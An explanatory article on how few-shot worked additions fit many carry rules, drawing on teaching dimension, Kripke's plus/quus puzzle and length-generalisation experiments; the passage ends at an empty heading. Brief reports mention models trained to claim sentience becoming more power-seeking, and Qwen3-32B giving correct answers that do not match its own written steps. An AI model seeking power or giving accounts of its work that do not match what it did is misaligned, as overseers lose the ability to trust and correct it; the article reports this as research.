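# Ambiguity in few-shot demonstrations: how several rules can fit the same worked additions

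## Column addition and learning from examples in a prompt

Few-shot demonstrations are a small number of solved examples that a user puts before a question to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Writing out three worked examples is often an easier way to convey a task than writing good instructions. But the examples show results without stating the rule behind them, and quite often several different rules would have produced the same results.

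A single worked addition can fit more than one rule for carrying. Suppose a model receives one solved sum, 182 + 376 = 558, with the carries written out: 2 and 6 make 8, carry 0; 8 and 7 make 15, write 5 and carry 1; 1 and 3 and the carried 1 make 5, carry 0. The 1 is carried because 15 is more than 9, but the example doesn't give that reason. A reader with no schooling could conclude that you carry whenever one digit is odd and the other even, which is true of 8 and 7 and false of the other two pairs. This odd-even rule gets the whole example right, but if the model used it to add 45 and 27, it would get 62 instead of 72, because 5 and 7 are both odd and it wouldn't carry the 1.

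The sum 182 + 376 comes from *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* by Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), who call the carry rule "highly ambiguous from just this example". They also say that arithmetic is convenient for studying this problem because an algorithm such as addition can be specified without ambiguity. The correct rule is therefore known, and anyone can check a rival rule by hand.

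### The carry, exactly

Column addition lines up two numbers at their right-hand ends and works through the columns from right to left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the procedure as a short set of formulas. Number the columns from 0, starting at the right. If column i holds the digits aᵢ and bᵢ, and cᵢ is the carry coming in from the column to its right, then for two numbers:

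- column total: Tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ, with c₀ = 0
- written digit: sᵢ = Tᵢ mod 10
- outgoing carry: cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋

"Mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by ten, which is the last digit of the total, and the brackets mean "round down". With two numbers, the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1, and the third formula means "carry 1 if the column total is 10 or more". Any carry left over after the last column becomes the first digit of the answer.

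The column total differs from the digit sum, aᵢ + bᵢ, because it includes the incoming carry. In many columns this difference doesn't affect the outgoing carry. It does in the tens column of 147 + 255 = 402, an example from Baeumel and colleagues, where the digit sum is 9 but the incoming carry makes the column total 10.

| Column | Digit sum | Incoming carry | Column total | Written digit | Outgoing carry |
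|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The 4 and the 5 in the tens column add to 9, which produces no carry on its own, but the 1 carried from the units raises the total to 10, so the column carries a 1 to the hundreds. An incoming carry makes this difference only when a column's digits sum to 9. If they sum to 8 or less, the total stays below 10 even with an incoming carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, the column produces a carry either way. A carry can therefore pass through a long row of columns whose digits each sum to 9. In 9980 + 29 = 10009, the carry starts in the tens, where 8 and 2 make 10, and passes through both 9s to become the leading 1.

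Here, a boundary column is one with a total of 9 or 10, the totals on either side of the point where carrying begins. All four columns of 9980 + 29 are boundary columns.

Another complication is that a language model writes its answer from left to right, whereas a person adding on paper writes the units digit first. If the model goes straight to the answer, it must produce the 4 of 402 before it has written anything about the units. To get that 4 right, it has to account for a carry that starts two columns to the right.

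### Prompts and in-context learning

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. The model processes text in pieces called tokens. Some models split numbers into single digits, while others, such as Llama-3, typically split them into groups of three. A prompt is the text a user supplies, and the model's answer is its continuation of that text.

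Such a model can be adapted to a task in two ways. Fine-tuning trains it further, usually on thousands of examples, and changes its weights. In-context learning adapts the model through the contents of the prompt, without changing the weights, and the effect doesn't persist once the prompt is gone. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought the idea to wide attention with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They compared zero-shot prompts, which have an instruction and no solved examples, with one-shot prompts, which add a single example, and few-shot prompts, which have several (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, though three or eight are common elsewhere).

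"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that, on 2,000 random sums of four-digit numbers, GPT-3 got 4.0% right with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with the full few-shot prompt. These figures are long out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but they isolate the effect of demonstrations, since the network was identical in all three conditions and only the text before the question changed.

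The figures don't show how the demonstrations helped. GPT-3 may have learned something about how to add from the examples, or it may already have had some ability to add from its training, in which case the examples mostly signalled that addition was the task. It is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. But it could still have learned the method in training. The paper deliberately uses "in-context learning" for both possibilities, learning a task afresh and recognising a familiar one. This makes it hard to tell which carry rule a model took from its examples, because a correct sum may depend little on them.

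### One sum in three formats

Demonstrations vary in how much of the work they show. The simplest give only a question and its answer, such as 147 + 255 = 402.

A scratchpad adds written intermediate steps before the answer. The format comes from Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, and in it the same sum looks like this:

```
1 4 7 + 2 5 5 , C: 0
1 4 + 2 5 , 2 C: 1
1 + 2 , 0 2 C: 1
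, 4 0 2 C: 0
4 0 2
```

Each line removes one column from the right, adds a digit to the growing answer after the comma, and records the current carry after "C:". The model now writes the units first, as people do on paper, and can look back at a carry it has already written instead of having to anticipate it. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models trained on bare answers failed completely on the longer sums, while the accuracy of those trained with scratchpads rose steadily with model size. However, fine-tuning on 100,000 sums leaves far less room for a mistaken carry rule than the three or so examples a prompt might hold.

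The third format is the chain of thought, in which the example explains its steps in words. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced its use in prompts, with eight hand-written examples for most of its sets of mathematical word problems. For the running sum, the explanation might read: "Seven and five make twelve, so write 2 and carry 1. Four, five and the carried 1 make ten, so write 0 and carry 1. One, two and the carried 1 make four. The answer is 402."

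Writing out the carries reveals less about when to carry than one might expect. Someone who already knows how written digits work can recover every carry from the answer alone. For example, if a column contains 4 and 5 and the answer has a 0 there, a 1 must have been carried in, because 4 and 5 make only 9. The scratchpad shows the carries, which helps a great deal in doing the sum, but it gives no reason for them. In the figure where Nye and colleagues present their format, short comments explain each step for human readers, but the models' training text did not include them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the more general point that scratchpads preserve the intermediate state of a calculation without constraining or checking the move from one state to the next.

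In a chain of thought, "twelve, so carry 1" shows that the carry follows from the twelve, but not which property of twelve requires it. A chain of thought can also omit carries entirely. The ones that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison split up the second number instead. For example, 147 + 255 would become 147 + 200 = 347 and 347 + 55 = 402. Their algorithmic prompt includes the calculation that justifies each carry.

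### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

Task ambiguity arises when the input is clear but the demonstrations leave open which operation to perform on it. In 45 + 27, for example, every digit is legible, but the worked additions before it may fit several rules. This differs from the usual sense of "ambiguity", an unclear sentence, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a nurse who "handed the doctor her phone". There the task is clear (say whose phone it is), but the sentence lacks the information needed to do it. More context would resolve the nurse's sentence, whereas an ambiguous task needs an instruction or a further example on which the candidate rules disagree.

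A consistent rule gives the right output on every example shown, regardless of what it gives on other inputs. Examples are underspecified when two or more consistent rules disagree on some new input. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one consistent rule to another before it sees more evidence.

By these definitions the solved sum 182 + 376 is underspecified, and schooling gives people the inductive bias that stops them from noticing. People also have biases that nobody deliberately taught them. In one test by Tamkin and colleagues, participants saw two labelled sentences that differed in two features, the presence of a proper noun and the presence of a negation, and the instruction did not say which feature mattered. When the intended feature was negation, participants labelled the next sentence correctly every time. The researchers tentatively suggest that negation may be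 more salient to people. The models they tested showed no such preference, so a person writing examples for a model cannot assume that the model will use the feature that stands out to the writer.

This is one reason the subject comes up in work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Anyone who teaches a system by example relies on it to generalise as intended. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat alignment as the question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not seen. They note that a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields may depend on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. "Look for grass" is the counterpart of the odd-even rule in addition. With language models, the unintended lesson can be much harder to predict. Hunter,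 Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one trait at a time in three models, sometimes with only eight examples in a prompt, and measured the effect on 23 others. Models they trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking, and no method of predicting such side effects was clearly best. One response is to teach the reasons along with the behaviour. Anthropic, which develops Claude, did this in the constitution it published in January 2026, on the view that a model which understands why its makers want something will generalise better to new situations. Adding the reason for a carry to a worked sum applies the same idea on a small scale, where the result is much easier to check.

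### Two ways to get a sum wrong

A model can give a wrong answer because it inferred the wrong rule or because it made a mistake in applying the right one. Suppose a model answers 147 + 255 with 302. It may have taken from its examples the rule "carry when the digit sum is 10 or more", which ignores the incoming carry. That rule fits every column of 182 + 376, but in 147 + 255 it produces no carry from the tens column, where the digit sum is 9. Or the model may have the correct rule and have made a mistake in the tens column, where the total including the incoming carry is exactly 10. A scratchpad would look the same in both cases, with a 0 where the second carry should be, so more sums are needed to tell them apart. A model that consistently applies the mistaken rule will fail whenever a carry arrives at a digit sum of 9, while a model that makes occasional mistakes will get some of those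 sums right.

The second kind of failure also occurs with no examples in the prompt. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that could run code. The prompts contained no examples, so misreading one cannot explain these errors.

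## How many carry rules fit one worked addition

Zhou and colleagues support their point about 182 + 376 with two rival carry rules, but neither fits the sum. The first is to carry exactly when both digits are even. But the units digits, 2 and 6, are both even and produce no carry, while the tens digits, 8 and 7, aren't both even and do produce one. Under the second rule, the first pair of digits produces a carry, the second pair doesn't, and so on. Working from the right, this is backwards, because 2 and 6 produce no carry and 8 and 7 do. The rule also fails from the left, where the first pair, 1 and 3, produces no carry. A shorter workshop version of the paper includes no rival rules but mentions 8 + 7 before 2 + 6, which may be how the order got switched.

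The claim still holds despite these slips in its illustration, because many other rules do fit the worked sum. One is the odd-even rule, which amounts to carrying whenever the digit sum is odd. Another is to carry only in the second column from the right. A third is to carry whenever the top digit is larger than the bottom one. The table shows the carry that each rule produces in each column. A rule must produce 0, 1 and 0 to fit the worked sum.

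| Rule | Units: 2 + 6 | Tens: 8 + 7 | Hundreds: 1 + 3, plus 1 carried in | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total is 10 or more (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both digits are even | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First pair carries, second doesn't, and so on | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Digit sum is odd | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Second column only | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Top digit is larger than bottom digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

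The rules that fit this sum have little else in common. Given 21 + 10, which needs no carrying, the "second column" rule produces 131 and the "top digit" rule produces 141. Swapping the two numbers changes the "top digit" rule's answer to 31, which is correct.

Children who are still learning arithmetic sometimes adopt rules of this kind. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) describes pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column when a subtraction requires borrowing. For 365 − 109, they borrow from the hundreds instead of the tens and get 166 instead of 256. All their textbooks had introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the tens column is both the leftmost column and the next one along, so the examples fitted both rules. Only six of the 375 pupils with systematic errors made this error.

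### Counting the carry tables

The table lists only the rival rules that are easy to describe. To count all of them, we treat two rules as the same if they always produce the same carry, however they are worded. The carry out of a column can depend on the top digit (10 possibilities), the bottom digit (10) and the incoming carry (2), so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A carry rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each case, which gives 2²⁰⁰ possible rules.

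The sum 182 + 376 fills in three cells. Each of the other 197 could hold either of two values, so 2¹⁹⁷ tables (about 2 × 10⁵⁹) fit the example, and only one of them is correct.

That number leaves out the "second column" rule, since a 200-cell table doesn't record which column it is being used in. If the table did record the column, three-digit sums would need 100 cells for the units, where no carry can arrive, and 200 for each of the other two columns. The worked sum would again fill in three cells, leaving 2⁴⁹⁷ possible tables, and the number grows with every column added.

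Nearly all of these tables are patternless, and a reasonable learner would not take them seriously. Some restrictions seem natural. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so perhaps the carry shouldn't depend on which digit is on top. Perhaps it should depend only on the digit sum and the incoming carry, or only on the two added together. Each assumption cuts the number of surviving rules enormously:

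| What the carry may depend on | Cells | Rules that fit 182 + 376 |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits and the incoming carry | 200 | 2¹⁹⁷, about 2 × 10⁵⁹ |
| The same, but ignoring which digit is on top | 110 | 2¹⁰⁷, about 1.6 × 10³² |
| The digit sum and the incoming carry | 38 | 2³⁵, about 34 billion |
| The column total only | 20 | 2¹⁷, or 131,072 |

The example contributed the same three facts in every row, so the reduction from row to row comes entirely from what the learner assumed beforehand. Even in the last row, where the learner assumes that the carry depends only on the column total, more than a hundred thousand rules remain. One of them is to carry whenever the total is a multiple of three. It fits because the totals in 182 + 376 are 8, 15 and 5, and 15 is both the only multiple of three and the only total that produces a carry.

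### Rules with a threshold

Suppose the learner also assumes that if one column total produces a carry, every larger total does too. The rule is then "carry when the column total is at least t", and the learner only has to find t. It can be any whole number from 0 (always carry) to 20 (never carry), which gives 21 possible rules. The correct rule has t = 10.

In the worked sum, totals of 5 and 8 don't produce a carry and a total of 15 does. So t must be more than 8 and no more than 15, which leaves seven rules, t = 9 to t = 15.

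A second example, 14 + 28 = 42, rules out some of the rival rules but still leaves more than one. Its units total 12 and produce a carry. The digit sum there is even, the column is not the second one, and the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, so this column eliminates three rival rules that fitted the first sum. But the column totals of 12 and 4, combined with the three totals from the first sum, only narrow the threshold to t = 9, 10, 11 or 12. The multiple-of-three rule also still fits, since 12 is a multiple of three and 4 isn't.

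To settle t completely, the examples need a column that totals 9 with no carry, which shows that t is more than 9, and a column that totals 10 with a carry, which shows that t is no more than 10. Both are necessary because columns that total 8 or less still allow t = 9, and columns that total 11 or more still allow t = 11, however many times they appear. The wrong rules closest to the correct one are therefore the last to be ruled out.

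These late-surviving rules are also the hardest to notice in use. If the incoming carry is right, the rule t = 15 gives the wrong carry on totals from 10 to 14, which make up about 37.5% of columns in random sums. The rule t = 9 gives the wrong carry only when the total is exactly 9, in about 9.5% of columns. Someone testing a model on a few easy sums could easily miss it. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors in the models they tested cluster in the same boundary columns, even without examples in the prompt.

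Children learning subtraction have made a similar mistake at a boundary. The correct rule is to borrow when the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, but VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, reports that some pupils also borrow when the digits are equal. Their textbooks had many columns with a smaller top digit and many with a larger one, but few with equal digits, and no lesson drew attention to those. A pupil could therefore adopt either rule without contradicting anything in the book. The error was very uncommon, appearing in two of 1,147 pupils, so it is evidence only that a gap in the examples can mislead a learner.

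### How often random sums settle the threshold

Boundary columns are not rare. A column totals 9 when its digits sum to 9 with no incoming carry or to 8 with one. It totals 10 when its digits sum to 10 with no incoming carry or to 9 with one. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, nine sum to 8, ten sum to 9 and nine sum to 10.

How often a carry arrives is therefore part of the calculation. Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, give the answer, which they credit to John Holte: when the digits of two long numbers are random, the carry is 1 half the time. This gives:

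- chance of a total of 9: ½ × 10/100 + ½ × 9/100 = 9.5%
- chance of a total of 10: ½ × 9/100 + ½ × 10/100 = 9.5%

No other total is more common than these two. The figures differ slightly in the units and tens columns, because no carry enters the units and a carry enters the tens only 45% of the time. In the units column, a total of 9 has a 10% chance and a total of 10 has a 9% chance.

The examples must include both kinds of boundary column. If we treat the columns as independent, each has a 19% chance of being a boundary column, so the first one appears after about 5.3 columns on average (1/0.19). A column with the other boundary total then takes about 10.5 more (1/0.095), which makes about 16 columns in all.

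The chance that n columns include both totals is

1 − 2(0.905)ⁿ + (0.81)ⁿ

Here 0.905ⁿ is the chance that one particular total never appears. The 0.81ⁿ term is the chance that neither appears, and it corrects for counting that case twice. A single three-digit sum includes both totals about 5% of the time. Three such sums, a fairly typical number for a short prompt, include both about a third of the time, and five sums (fifteen columns) include both about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of including both takes 37 columns, or a little over twelve sums.

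Columns aren't independent, since each passes its carry to the next. Diaconis and Fulman describe the carries as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the previous one. But the effect here is tiny. A total of 10 sends a 1 to the next column, which raises the chance of another 10 from 9.5% to 10%. Tracking the carries exactly through one long sum raises the average wait from 15.8 columns to 15.9.

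All of this applies to a learner that has already assumed a threshold. A learner that treats the 200 cells as separate facts would have to see every one, so the examples would have to list the whole rule. With random sums, that would take nearly 1,200 columns on average.

### Choosing the columns

Someone who knows the rule can choose a sum that identifies it. In 45 + 64 = 109, the units total 9 and don't carry, while the tens total 10 and do, so this one sum fixes the carry threshold t at 10. With random columns, it would take about sixteen to fix t instead of two.

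*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a threshold between 0 and 1. To locate it to within 0.001, a learner needs about 1,000 random examples. If the learner can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just on each side, however fine the required precision. The gap is smaller for addition because there are only 21 thresholds to tell apart. A learner that could ask about any total would need at most five questions.

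Goldman and Kearns turned this into a general measure, the teaching dimension. Under the definition that Goldman and Kearns (1992) give in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a teaching sequence for a rule is a set of solved examples that only that rule fits, out of some stated class of rules. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule needs the most examples. In symbols, for a class C,

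TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The examples must work for any learner that sticks to rules consistent with what it has seen. Goldman and Kearns added this condition to prevent collusion, in which the teacher and learner agree on a code in advance. For example, the choice of sum could stand for the number of the rule, and one example would always be enough.

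The teaching dimension is 2 for carry thresholds. It rises to 20 for rules that can depend on the column total in any way, and to 200 for unrestricted tables, because any cell the teacher leaves out could still hold either value. Addition is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the class of rules.

A modest change in the class already makes a difference. The sum 45 + 64 fixes the threshold, but a learner that also considered "carry in the second column only" would find that this rule fits perfectly. Changing the sum to 35 + 55 = 90 puts the total of 10 in the units and the total of 9 in the tens, which removes the "second column" rule along with the odd-sum and top-digit rules. But it doesn't remove "carry when the digit sum is 10 or more", the rule that ignores the incoming carry. To cover that possibility, allow one threshold on the digit sum for columns with no incoming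 carry and another for columns with one. The correct values are 10 and 9, and fixing both takes four columns. A single sum can hold them all:

| Column of 3265 + 5744 = 9009 | Digit sum | Incoming carry | Outgoing carry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 | 0 | 0 | Without an incoming carry, 9 is too small |
| Tens | 10 | 0 | 1 | Without an incoming carry, 10 is enough |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 1 | With an incoming carry, 9 is enough |
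| Thousands | 8 | 1 | 0 | With an incoming carry, 8 is too small |

The prompt that Zhou and colleagues used in their own experiments contains the sums 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. Six of the eleven columns are boundary columns, three with a total of 9 and three with a total of 10. Random sums of the same lengths would have about two boundary columns in all. The first two sums contain every kind of column in the table above, so they determine both thresholds.

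Yet the "top digit" rule also fits those two sums in all seven of their columns, counting a blank space as a zero. In 9980 + 29, the top digit is larger in the tens, hundreds and thousands, and those are the only columns that carry. The rule fails only in the third sum, at 8 + 1, where the top digit is larger but there is no carry. So a set of examples can rule out every wrong threshold and still fit a rule that doesn't use a threshold.

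The problem also arises in a class of only 201 rules, made up of the correct carry table and 200 others, each wrong in a different cell. Goldman and Kearns analyse a class with this structure and show that it is as hard to teach as a class of its size can be. Showing the correct entry for one cell rules out only the table that is wrong there, so a teacher of the correct rule has to show all 200 cells. Each faulty table can be taught with one example, the cell where it is wrong. Without the correct table, the class would have a teaching dimension of 1.

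People don't naturally choose boundary examples. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 volunteers to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each volunteer first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from easiest to hardest to grasp, and then showed some of them to the robot with the right label. Nobody started at the dividing line, although showing the two objects on either side of it would have been the shortest way to teach the threshold. Twenty volunteers started with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable, and most of them said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear cases.

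Khan and colleagues argue that starting with extreme cases can be sensible. Two real objects that are almost equally easy to hold may still differ in size, colour or weight. If a learner doesn't yet know which feature matters, such a pair fits many rules about the wrong features and hardly any about the right one. A toothbrush and a building differ more clearly in how easy they are to hold, though they don't show much about where the boundary is. In their model, each rule uses one feature and the learner picks at random among the rules that fit. Under these assumptions, starting with extreme cases gives a lower average error than starting at the boundary.

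Both kinds of example are therefore useful in demonstrating addition. A column such as 1 + 2 or 9 + 8 doesn't show whether carrying starts at 9, 10 or 11, but it may eliminate a rule about odd digits or position. If the competing rules are known, choosing examples becomes a covering problem, where the aim is to find the fewest columns that together contradict every wrong rule. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, but picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules at each step comes reasonably close.

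The method needs a list of competing rules. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who uses the teaching dimension has to know which rules the learner is considering. There are 21 such rules for a threshold learner, and a person can check them in a minute, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

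## Whether any finite set of examples can fix a rule

All of those counts started from a chosen class of rules, such as thresholds or 200-cell tables. Without such a restriction, another rule always fits. One is to carry correctly in the four rightmost columns and never carry after that. It fits 182 + 376, 3265 + 5744 and all three sums in the prompt of Zhou and colleagues, because none of them has a fifth column to add. But it makes 50,000 + 60,000 equal 10,000. A five-column example could rule it out, but the same rule with its limit moved to five columns would still fit.

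### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke built a well-known puzzle on this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function called quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

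- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as writing, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples instantiating this function." The number 57 is not special, since everyone has some largest number they have added.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, whatever Jones means by her words, and that Jones remembers her past sums perfectly and calculates without mistakes. But the sceptic argues that nothing about Jones's past made "+" stand for plus and not quus. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can find out which one it stood for.

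Jones might reply that she learned a procedure rather than a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has used the word "count" only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can say that she meant "quount", which matches counting on every heap she has met so far. The instruction "carry when the column total is 10 or more" has the same problem. Including it in a prompt would rule out many wrong rules in practice, but the sceptic could always find another reading of it.

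Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar problem for induction, which means drawing general conclusions from observed cases. An object is "grue" if it is green before some chosen time and blue afterwards. If that time is still in the future, every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well.

Goodman's problem is about what the evidence supports, and Kripke's is about what a person means. Few-shot demonstrations raise both problems. The model has to infer the rule behind a few worked sums, which is Goodman's problem. Anyone who then tests the model has to infer which rule it adopted from a finite list of its answers, which is closer to Kripke's.

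### Replies to the sceptic

One reply appeals to what Jones would say as well as what she has said. Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and in the same way Jones was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. This rules out the original quus, but some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so Jones has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore define a new function, "skaddition", which matches addition for all numbers small enough for Jones to be disposed to add and gives 5 for the rest.

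According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Simon Blackburn argues that a disposition can cover cases that never arise, since a glass would also break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that it would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers, and she would then no longer be a human being.

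The reply also has trouble with mistakes. If Smith regularly forgets to carry and says 19 + 19 is 28, most people would say he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions settle what he means, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren tries to repair the account by counting only answers that a person gives in normal conditions, when clear-headed and sober, and by requiring the proportion of wrong answers to shrink towards zero as the questions continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function, and kept giving ordinary sums by mistake, would also pass.

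A language model's dispositions are easier to establish than a person's. If its weights are fixed and it always outputs the most probable next token, it gives one definite answer to each prompt, and anyone can find its answer to 68 + 57 by running it. But it can process only a limited amount of text, so its dispositions, like a person's, cover only finitely many sums. Smith's case also still applies, because a list of answers doesn't show which are mistakes and which are correct applications of an odd rule.

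Another reply is that plus is simpler. David Lewis holds that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, where Lewis first used it, and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from their past behaviour. Their objection matters much less for few-shot demonstrations, because a learner new to a task does have to infer the rule. Simplicity is then a good reason to choose plus, but the preference for it comes from the learner rather than the examples.

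Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact about Jones alone makes her mean plus. He says that others can still properly describe her as meaning plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and that they correct her when she strays. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite as well, so everyone's answers together still fit skaddition. Correction does help in practice, and a user can add a correction to a prompt whenever a model gets a sum wrong. But each correction is just one more example, and it excludes only the rules that give a different answer for that sum.

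### Examples without end

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) considers a learner who receives an endless series of examples and guesses a rule after each one. Gold was studying how a learner could identify a language from its sentences, but the idea also works for arithmetic. The learner learns a class of rules "in the limit" if, whichever rule in the class is the true one, it eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it.

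Suppose the class contains plus and a version of quus for every possible cutoff. The learner can guess plus until an example gives 5 where plus would give a different answer, and from then on guess the version of quus with the highest cutoff that still fits. If plus is the true rule, the learner is right from the start. If the true rule is a version of quus, an example with a large enough number eventually rules out plus, and the learner reaches the exact cutoff after a finite number of changes.

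So this class is learnable, but the learner can never tell that it has finished. After a million ordinary sums, every quus whose cutoff is above the numbers seen so far still fits. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, raise a deeper objection: learning in the limit assumes that words keep their meaning while examples accumulate, which the sceptic disputes. For few-shot demonstrations, the more immediate problem is that the prompt ends after a few examples, so a guarantee about what happens eventually doesn't cover it.

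This approach does give a reason to guess the ordinary rule first. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Oliver Schulte applies it to Goodman's emeralds and finds that efficient methods choose "green". Suppose the candidates are "all green" and a version of "all grue" for each possible date. A learner who starts with green changes its mind at most once, because the first blue emerald identifies the date. A learner who starts with grue may have to change twice, once when its chosen date passes and new emeralds are still green, and again if emeralds found after a later date are blue. Like the teaching dimension, this result depends on the list of candidates.

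### Models on numbers longer than their training

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. In their view, a model's training data corresponds to Jones's past sums, and a test set only adds more cases to a finite list. A high score alone therefore can't establish that a model has acquired the rule.

Six models were each fine-tuned on 50,000 additions, with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested on 2,000 sums at the same lengths and 2,000 in each of two longer ranges. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

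| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

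GPT-2 and OPT did badly even at the lengths they trained on, so their results show little about the length at which a learned rule stops working. The other four models had mostly learned to add at those lengths, but their accuracy collapsed within one or two digits beyond them.

Presenting the numbers in other ways delayed the drop in accuracy until the sums were longer. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about the size and digits of each number, it correctly answered 73.4% of sums one or two digits longer than those in its training and 10.4% of sums three or four digits longer. When they instead labelled each digit with its column, which adds no information about carrying, the figures were 72.9% and 34.2%.

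### A quus-like rule or a fault in execution

These collapses look like quus, since the models add correctly only up to a certain size. Occasional slips can't explain them. If Llama-3.2-1B made mistakes at a steady rate per column, its 94.4% accuracy at trained lengths would imply about 90% accuracy with one or two more digits, but it got only 0.1% right.

So the model may still be following the same rule beyond the edge of its training data, even though something else changes there. It has had no practice with a sixteenth digit and may fail to represent it or to line it up with the matching digit in the other number. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures both the ability to represent longer numbers and the ability to apply the addition procedure to them. The gain from column labels suggests that lining up digits caused much of the trouble, at least for Qwen3-0.6B. This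 evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers trained the model with the labels in place and it could have learned a different rule as a result.

The wrong answers would be better evidence than the scores. A model that ignored everything past the fifteenth digit would make the same predictable error every time, whereas one that mixed up the columns would probably make many different errors. Kripke similarly says that a person who gets a sum wrong can still count as adding if the mistake fits the usual procedure. Answering "5" to 68 + 57 doesn't fit that procedure.

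In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put the rule in the prompt, so the models didn't have to infer it. The prompt set out column addition as a short program, including the formula for the carry, and asked for the state of the calculation after every column. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct went from 82% to 0%. A fault in executing the program is a much more natural explanation than a misreading of it, though the sceptic could argue for the latter.

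Qwen3-32B's written steps make it hard to tell which rule it was using. It removed the used-up digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about what it would get by always writing the same carry. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 for every digit of the result, reached a final state that stood for 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. With this model, we can't safely infer a wrong carry rule from a wrong written carry, or infer from a correct answer that it followed the rule in the prompt.

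### When a finite set is enough

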